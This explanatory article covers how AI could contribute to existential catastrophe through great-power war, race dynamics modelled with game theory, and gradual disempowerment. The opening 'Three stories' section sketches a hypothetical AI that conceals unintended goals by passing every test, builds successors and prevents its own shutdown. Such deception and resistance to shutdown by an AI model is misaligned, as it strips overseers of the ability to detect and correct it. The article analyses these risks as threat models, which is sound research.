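# Pathways to AI existential catastrophe through war and coordination failure

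## What are these pathways, and what makes a catastrophe existential?

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Researchers who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one have mostly studied direct misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and themselves take power from humanity or destroy it. But AI could also lead people to harm one another. It could provoke or worsen a war between great powers, the strongest countries or blocs. It could also contribute to a coordination failure, in which every party ends up worse off than if they had acted together. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that even current and near-term AI could add to existential risk indirectly, and that the danger does not depend on a misaligned general intelligence.

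### Three stories

In one possible misalignment scenario, a company uses an AI system to do its AI research. The system has picked up goals nobody meant to give it, but nobody notices because it behaves well in every test. It designs more capable successors with the same goals, and the company gives them control of data centres, money and laboratories. By the time the staff try to shut the systems down, the systems can prevent them or anyone else from doing so.

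Suppose instead that AI systems do exactly what their operators ask. A government learns that a rival state is a few months from building AI far more capable than people at planning, hacking and weapons research. It expects the owner of such AI to dictate terms to everyone else. It tries to sabotage the project with cyberattacks, fails, and fires missiles at the data centres. The rival hits back, allies join in, and the exchange grows into a world war. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) describes a related scenario called the "60 Second War". The United States and China quarrel over Taiwan and advanced AI, arm themselves with new bioweapons, drone swarms and nuclear weapons, and go to war when China invades Taiwan.

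People could also lose control without an attack or an AI turning against them. In this scenario, firms hand more of their decisions to AI because rivals that do so grow faster, and armies and ministries follow for similar reasons. People keep the right to overrule the systems, but doing so takes time, and those who do it tend to fall behind. After some decades nobody understands the economy well enough to redirect it, and it produces whatever wins in competition, which may be far from what people value. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Allan Dafoe calls the general process value erosion. When upholding a human value makes it harder to compete, intense competition pushes decision-makers to give the value up.

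None of this is a forecast. The stories are worth keeping apart because they call for different remedies, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) accordingly draws separate causal maps for sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk. A method for making AI reliably obedient would remove most of the danger from the misalignment story. It would do little to prevent the war, because the attacker in that story is afraid that the rival's AI will obey the rival.

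### A billion deaths and a recovery

The standard definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In an interview with Fitch, Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), described two existential catastrophes other than extinction. In one, a disaster destroys civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. In the other, a totalitarian regime gains power over the whole world and nobody can escape it. The second is an example of lock-in, a lasting state of the world that later generations cannot undo.

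A global catastrophe kills or harms people on a vast scale but leaves humanity able to recover. *Extinction of the human species* cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population.

A war that killed a billion people would be many times deadlier than both world wars together, and a global catastrophe by any of these thresholds. It would also leave more than seven billion people alive, roughly the population of the mid-2010s. If the survivors rebuilt their cities and regained their science and industry over a century or two, the war would not be existential. With the same death toll, it would be existential if it ended in a world dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow. Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on the future it leaves humanity, and the death toll is only a rough guide to that.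 Bostrom expects that humanity would eventually rebuild even after a nuclear war caused a complete collapse, so anyone who calls such a war existential has to explain why recovery would fail.

To explain why the line belongs there, Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw it between the two wars, because the survivors of the 99% war could repopulate a planet that will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. This argument depends on a contestable view about people who do not exist yet. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that it is unclear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" theories, which give weight to how well people's lives go but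 little or none to adding new people. Someone who holds such a theory might still regard a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves also raises the practical difficulty that nobody can observe at the time whether a catastrophe is permanent. Someone living just after a dictator used AI to help seize the world could think the takeover almost certainly permanent and be wrong, because the regime might fall after forty years. Greaves prefers to judge an event by how much of the future's expected value it destroys, given the evidence. The takeover would then count as existential if it made a good future very unlikely, even if humanity later recovered.

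### Final causes and risk factors

War and failed coordination can each be either the final cause of a catastrophe or a contributing cause. A war is the final cause if its weapons kill everyone or its victor imposes a permanent regime. It is a contributing cause if a government close to defeat puts an untested AI system in charge of its forces and that system then takes over. Misalignment is the final cause in that case, but the catastrophe might not have happened without the war. Failed coordination is the final cause in the slow erosion scenario. It is a contributing cause when a race to reach advanced AI first leads a developer to skip the tests that would have exposed a misaligned system.

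Ord calls a contributing cause a risk factor. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* entry, restating *The Precipice*, defines this as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor lowers that probability.

In a long interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explains how to measure one. Estimate the total existential risk over the coming century. Then imagine a button that rules out the factor and changes nothing else directly, and estimate the total again. The difference is the factor's contribution:

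contribution of a factor = total risk − total risk if the factor were absent

Ord guesses that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of the total existential risk. Ord puts that total at one in six, so great-power war contributes about one in sixty, or a little under two percentage points. These are personal judgements, not estimates from a data set. The method is still useful because it allows comparison between the existential risk from a war that might never kill everyone and the risk from an asteroid that would.

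Contributions measured this way need not add up to the total. Suppose, for illustration, that two percentage points of risk come from a single chain in which hostility between states makes developers rush, and one of them releases a misaligned system as a result. Ending the hostility would remove the two points, and so would stopping the rush while the hostility continued. Crediting each factor separately would therefore count four points of risk instead of two. This matters when people rank the pathways, because the shares assigned to war and misalignment can include the same risk.

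Ord gives two cautions about risk factors. First, several disasters are unlikely to strike together by chance. If two independent events each have a one in a hundred chance of happening, both will occur only one time in ten thousand, so a risk factor matters much only if it makes the other disaster substantially more likely. Second, almost anything, from poor schooling to a slow economy, might be a risk factor for something, so people could use the concept to relabel whatever they were already working on. On the other hand, Dafoe observes that a policy against smoking can do more about cancer than an investment in chemotherapy, even though smoking comes much earlier in the causal chain.

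AI can also be a risk factor, with war as the final cause. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) used a definition of this kind, in which people deliberately use weapons but the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk long relied on two categories, misuse and accident. Misuse covers unethical uses of AI, most clearly malicious ones, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. Accident covers AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on the person or machine involved in that step. They added a third category, structure, for the ways a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives.

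Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Its schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to the disaster while working as their builders intended, though historians still argue about how much they mattered.

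The same thing could happen with AI and nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If AI becomes good enough at analyzing satellite images and other sensor data to locate hidden missiles and submarines, a state that relied on hiding them will have to fear losing them in a single attack. In a crisis, it will be under pressure to escalate before it loses them, even if all it wants is to survive. War could then start without the AI malfunctioning or anyone misusing it, and the fighting might not involve autonomous weapons.

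Structural risk can therefore arise without malice or a technical fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the danger. It often would if the agent were a terrorist or a careless engineer, but it may hardly help with the frightened nuclear state, since a wiser leader would inherit the same exposed missiles and the same few minutes in which to decide. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

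Structure also affects how people build and use AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

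The Uber case also shows that the headings overlap. Its last step was an accident, but the incentives make it structural too, and one could reasonably add that the engineers might have refused. A race that ends with a misaligned system in power would also fit more than one heading. The meaning of "misuse" varies as well. Martin applies it to every catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions, including wars, whereas the survey's definitions keep war separate. The narrower sense, deliberate harm outside a war between states, is more useful when the subject is war.

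### The vocabulary of rivalry

Two more terms help explain why a state might attack a rival's AI project. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, so one system could replace an accountant, a programmer or a chemist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "superintelligence" for systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, which presumably include planning a military campaign.

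A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Large leads often fall short of this. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union neither submitted nor gave up its own bomb project. It is unclear whether superintelligence would provide a decisive advantage, but a government that believes it would has a motive to act either way.

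A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond. For example, a state may break into a rival's networks only to get early warning of an attack. But the same access would help it launch its own attack, and a rival that discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell whether its purpose is warning or attack.

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive war because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, years before Iraq could have had a nuclear weapon, was preventive. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. A missile strike on a rival's data centres to stop it from finishing a superintelligence would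 be preventive, since the rival need not be planning an attack. But the rival could conclude that its nuclear forces were the next target and launch them pre-emptively.

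## Why would AI developers and states race when racing endangers them all?

A developer that lost control of a powerful AI system would suffer along with everyone else, which gives it a reason to be careful. But it can't control how careful its rivals are. If it slows down to run more tests, its system becomes safer, but a rival becomes more likely to finish first. Whether it hurries depends on how far ahead it is, how much it minds losing and what it expects the rival to do. Several researchers have modelled this choice mathematically. Their models are far too simple to predict what a real company or government will do, but they help show which beliefs lead to a race.

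### Lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

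Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the runner-up might then overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To draw level with a leader at safety s, the runner-up must go down to s − Δ. Winning there is worth s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking if

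s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing the race, so its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead exceeds the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, though they explain the runner-up's reasoning in words and leave out the algebra. With a lead of 0.2 it gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
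|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, the runner-up could draw level only at a safety level of 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the runner-up gains nothing by catching up and stays behind. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could have overtaken it at just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing.

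In the model, a team's "enmity" is its loss if a rival succeeds in its place, divided by its loss if there is a disaster. A government that thinks extinction is a hundred times as bad as losing the race has an enmity of 0.01, however much it dislikes its rival, and a lead of 0.01 is enough to make it completely careful. The bottom two rows of the table describe teams that think defeat is at least half as bad as disaster.

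When teams know one another's capabilities, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the average gap between the top two falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five, and the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take chances, and they are less likely to win against many others.

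Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both. A team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to cut its precautions, and a team that doesn't know the capabilities cannot tell whether the race is close. But private information can be riskier than public information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that public information is usually less risky than private information, because rivals may also learn that they are far apart and compete less hard. The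 models therefore give no general reason to prefer secrecy, which also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the first team to finish takes the only prize, all teams agree on how much risk a given level of safety leaves, and they cannot make binding agreements. Most importantly, skipping precautions always makes a team faster. If precautions didn't slow teams down, every team in the model would choose complete safety.

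### When safer technology raises the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study a race in which two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, each state can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Both would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

A safety advance can increase the total risk, as it does in one worked case with enmity at 0.3. If deploying the strongest available version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, there is an equilibrium (a set of choices that neither state would want to change alone) in which both states wait at first and deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If researchers reduce the risk of the strongest version to 16%, the only equilibrium left is one in which both states deploy the strongest version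 they have at every stage, and the total risk rises. Drivers behave similarly when they go faster because their brakes have improved. Large enough safety improvements lower the total risk. Between bitter enemies, smaller improvements are enough, because such states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

Narrowing the gap between competitors can make a race safer or more dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, it does not take that gamble, and the danger grows if it catches up. But a hostile laggard that is only slightly behind may see cutting corners as its one chance of winning, and then the risk falls if it draws level. A government that keeps a hostile, capable rival slightly behind could therefore create more danger than if it let the rival catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* does not show this effect, because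 in its public-information case a smaller lead never makes the race safer. Judging by its title, the 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* seems to fit the case of the gambling laggard better.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Even if both sides would be better off with no race, it matters a great deal whether each would still race if it were sure the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to represent the view of people who favour racing. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

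| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Promising each other to hold back would not help, because each side would want to break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

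In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the AI race looks more like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still the best reply to racing, so a race can happen. But if both sides hold back, neither has a reason to start racing. The outcome depends on how confident each side is that the other will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care mainly about the order of the payoffs, but if we take the numbers literally, A should hold back whenever it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will.

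### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for an American lead in AI in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his claim that in a race with China, "the free world's very survival will be at stake." Anyone who believes this will find it hard to rely on a treaty, because a rival that cheated successfully would never face consequences. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes another advocate, who concludes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

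People who want to race may still care about safety. Some think that a careless rival will build superintelligence anyway, and that a careful developer needs a lead to have time for precautions. A company two years ahead can spend a year on tests and still lead, but a company two weeks ahead can't. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this with a formula in which a larger lead allows more safety. Advocates of racing also argue that slowing AI would delay its medical and economic benefits, and would slow safety research too, because safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems.

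The model supports the fear of a careless rival less than one might expect. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose the leader commits to complete safety and keeps its word. The runner-up overtakes it, but only needs to go slightly below a safety level of 0.8 to do so. The chance of disaster is then about 20%, compared with 60% when the leader cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. This is because both teams in the model fear disaster equally, and neither takes more risk than it needs to. The leader's racing would make the world safer in this case only if the runner-up were reckless enough to go below 0.4. Some real developer might be, perhaps because it does not believe the danger exists. But anyone who uses this argument needs evidence that the rival is that careless, not just hostile.

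### Would the winner be better off?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing but argues that they undermine it. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it. The second is that states are rational, know about this advantage and put their own survival first.

If superintelligence could defeat any military, it could defeat the military of a state that built it and lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman also think that loss of control is more likely if this assumption is true. Rivals could keep up with slow progress, so a decisive lead probably requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even a controlled system would give enormous power to the few people who ran it, and they might use it against their own country's institutions.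 A rival might also start a preventive war to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a well-informed state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that an agreement would not need perfect verification that each party is complying.

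That low threshold depends on how bad it is to be the only one who holds back. If a government expects permanent subjugation and puts that payoff at −20, it needs to be about 72% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The game is still a trust dilemma, but a nervous government would probably race. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar case, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead.

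Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at the trust dilemma in steps. They start with the prisoner's dilemma above and lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. A method for making AI obey its operators would address only some of these, and a race would leave less time to find such a method. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability.

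They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals could steal its model, sabotage its project or stay close enough behind to defend themselves. Even then, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Only the last step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, turns the game into a trust dilemma. They justify this increase mainly by the benefits of international cooperation, so a reader who doubts that cooperation would work can reject the conclusion.

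Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may overstate the case for racing in one respect. When they first account for the risk of catastrophe, they lower the payoff for racing only when the rival races too, although a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that races gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

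Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, leave open which of the two games describes the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste. When the perceived risks are greater, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

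Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, provide formulas for where one game gives way to the other. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. The most important variable is how bad the catastrophe is. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, one can measure it by how far catastrophe falls below defeat, in units of the gap between defeat and victory. Their formulas then give roughly these results:

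| How bad catastrophe is | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

The thresholds are lower if the winner's advantage is smaller. If one state is well ahead, there can also be a range in which it pauses and the laggard races, much like the gambling laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

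On this model, someone who accepts the 15% figure should want to pause, even alone, if they think human extinction is at least ten times as bad as living under a rival's dominance, with both losses measured relative to victory. An official who expects loss of control to be a damaging accident from which the country would recover could fall in the top row. So the disagreement about racing is largely a disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence is. If it is anywhere near as dangerous as Roussel and colleagues assume, the trust dilemma describes the situation better than the prisoner's dilemma does. But a government that underestimates the danger will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

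### Does competition make developers less careful?

All these models assume that competition comes at the expense of caution. Uber's disabled emergency brake is one example from outside frontier AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how dangerous speed is. According to the editors' introduction, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector. So far the result may be a flawed consumer product, but Brundage expects the consequences to grow as AI becomes more capable and to include catastrophic security failures.

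Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge what their rivals can do. She suggests that a faster, more open race could shorten that period and give everyone a clearer picture of the risks. The editors point out that competition may itself make that openness less likely. Companies and states that fear losing their lead have good reason to hide their work.

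Developers' behaviour gives some support to Brundage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI promised a fifth of its secured computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI, but broke the promise and then disbanded the team in 2024. OpenAI has also opposed some proposed rules, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

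This evidence suggests that competition reduces caution, but it does not show by how much. Long hours are a sign of hurry, not necessarily of carelessness. A company may break a promise about computing power because of an internal dispute, or oppose a rule because complying would cost it money. Measuring the effect of competition would require knowing what the same company would have done without rivals, which nobody can observe.

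### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Arguments that the United States should race usually assume that China is already racing or soon will be. In 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks it is wrong to assume that China is racing to AGI. The main finding of his *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as reported by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and resources supports that assumption. His article for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon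 Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support.

There is also evidence that a race is under way. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition with China is real but questions whether it is a race for AGI in which the first to finish wins a permanent advantage.

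The dispute is partly about what counts as a race. Alibaba's roadmap shows that at least one large Chinese company says it wants superintelligence, but not that the Chinese government has started a crash programme to build it first. The distinction also applies to the United States, where companies have done most of the racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case against a state-led Chinese race seems fairly strong for the period it covers, but a government can change its plans quickly and might keep such a programme secret.

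Han and colleagues point out that people who believe they are in a race may feel obliged to cut corners on safety even if no race exists. If American officials wrongly conclude that China is racing, they may start their own national programme, which would give Chinese officials a good reason to begin the race that the Americans feared.

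## Can failed coordination end in catastrophe without a war or a rogue AI?

The race models describe competition to build powerful AI. Competition could also cause harm slowly, after AI systems that work well are on sale. Researchers call the slow handover of decisions to AI gradual disempowerment, and some fear it will lead to institutions that neither need people nor answer to them.

### The production web

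The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, work and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their job, and firms that use it less fall behind. The most automated firms trade increasingly with one another because they close deals faster. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and robot factories, so they need nothing from anyone else. Within a few years, most have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Critch calls this network the production web.

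For a while people do well. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to argue in court that the firms are harming anyone. Even the firms' own board members can't tell whether they are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the production web for basic needs and cannot stop it. The firms go on producing and use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not, until humanity dies out.

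Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, managers lose their jobs first; in another, engineers do; and in the last, some banks also automate and regulators demand detailed reports. All three end the same way because the same competitive pressure drives them. Critch compares this pressure to what keeps a group together on a walk to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. Shutting down one company would change little, because another would take its place.

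### Why institutions have needed people

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a more general argument. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have reliably served people only because they needed people to function. Employers have to pay workers enough to keep them, and businesses compete for the money those workers spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse to fire on a crowd. A culture whose members stopped working or raising children would die out, so the customs that last tend to keep people alive and productive.

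AI could end this dependence if it becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all of these roles. A firm could then operate without workers. A state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and police its citizens with machines. AI systems could produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship. Institutions might still treat people well, but their growth would no longer depend on it.

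Competition then pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. A bank whose AI approves loans in seconds takes customers from one whose staff need a day. Using the AI is a sensible choice for each bank, but if every bank does the same, eventually nobody in banking can judge the lending decisions. Such choices also affect other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the everyday example of a manager's AI assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for colleagues to organise their own work. The study found that how much influence others lose depends heavily on the assistant's objective and does not always grow with its capability, so better design could help.

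Kulveit and colleagues also expect changes in each system to make the others harder to correct. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on lobbying and persuasion, and a state that gets its revenue from these companies has reason to listen to them.

The weakest part of the argument may be the word "only" in its first claim. States already support many people who cannot work, although working voters may insist on this because they expect to grow old themselves. Oil-rich states are a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many of these governments are unaccountable, but Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and Norwegians kept control of the money. People may therefore be able to control institutions that do not need their labour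 if they secure that control beforehand. However, Norway still needs human officials, police and soldiers, which a fully automated state would not.

### States that hold back

The last version of Critch's story adds international rivalry. Some countries loosen their rules to attract production-web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen their own rules or lose influence.

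Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One requires human approval for important decisions and grows by 3% a year, while the other delegates freely to AI and grows by 10%. After 20 years the cautious country produces about a fifth of their combined output, and after 50 years less than 4%. Its government could reasonably fear for the country's independence, especially if the rival also delegates military decisions. It might drop the approval rule even if its citizens and officials all preferred to keep it.

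The strength of this pressure depends on how much the restriction slows growth. Suppose the cautious country dropped the approval rule and set aside just enough to keep its people fed and housed, so that it grew by 9.9% a year instead of 10%. After 50 years its economy would be only about 4% smaller than the rival's. A gap that small would not force anyone to let people starve, which makes the end of Critch's story less convincing. Requiring human approval could slow growth far more, because an AI system that can negotiate in seconds would have to wait days for a committee. Rivalry is therefore a greater threat to people's control than to their living standards, at least at first.

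In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will spread similarly everywhere. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers might soften the effects there, and the Communist Party's power over China's economy allows tighter control of how firms use AI. This variety would help if some countries kept people in charge and others could copy them, but the countries that kept people in charge would have to resist pressure to catch up with the rest.

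### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most discussion of existential risk from AI has assumed a sudden disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which a long series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative hypothesis differs from gradual disempowerment, in which institutions may run very efficiently but no longer for people's benefit.

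Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2035. Deepfakes (realistic AI-made forgeries) have made it almost impossible to tell real events from invented ones, mass surveillance has eroded trust in institutions, and AI trading has made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each problem might have been manageable on its own.

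Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why recovery would fail. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The scenario also relies partly on wars. It better supports treating AI's smaller harms as risk factors for existential catastrophe than as its final cause.

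### Would obedient AI warn people in time?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that its most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. If AI systems were aligned, the leaders of the main states and companies could use truthful, superintelligent advice to see whether their choices were leading to disaster and to agree on how to avoid it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

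Critch's story is open to this objection because, in it, training has given the companies' AI systems objectives that nobody fully understands. An obedient system would presumably tell its company's board that the oxygen was running out.

But an obedient AI might not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Imagine a board that meets its AI chief executive every week to check that the company is still doing what the board wants. A competitor stops holding such meetings and gains ground, so the board decides to stop too. The AI warns that its decisions will then drift from the board's wishes. The board believes the warning but stops the meetings anyway, because it expects to lose the company otherwise. Every other board does the same, although all of them would prefer to keep the meetings. The AI obeyed and gave good advice, but the boards have no agreement to slow down together.

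AI might help them make that agreement. Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy, because only a few states and companies matter and they deal with one another repeatedly. But he says it could fail if one country's AI can't trust a promise from another country's AI without inspecting that AI's training data and code, and the second country refuses for fear of revealing secrets.

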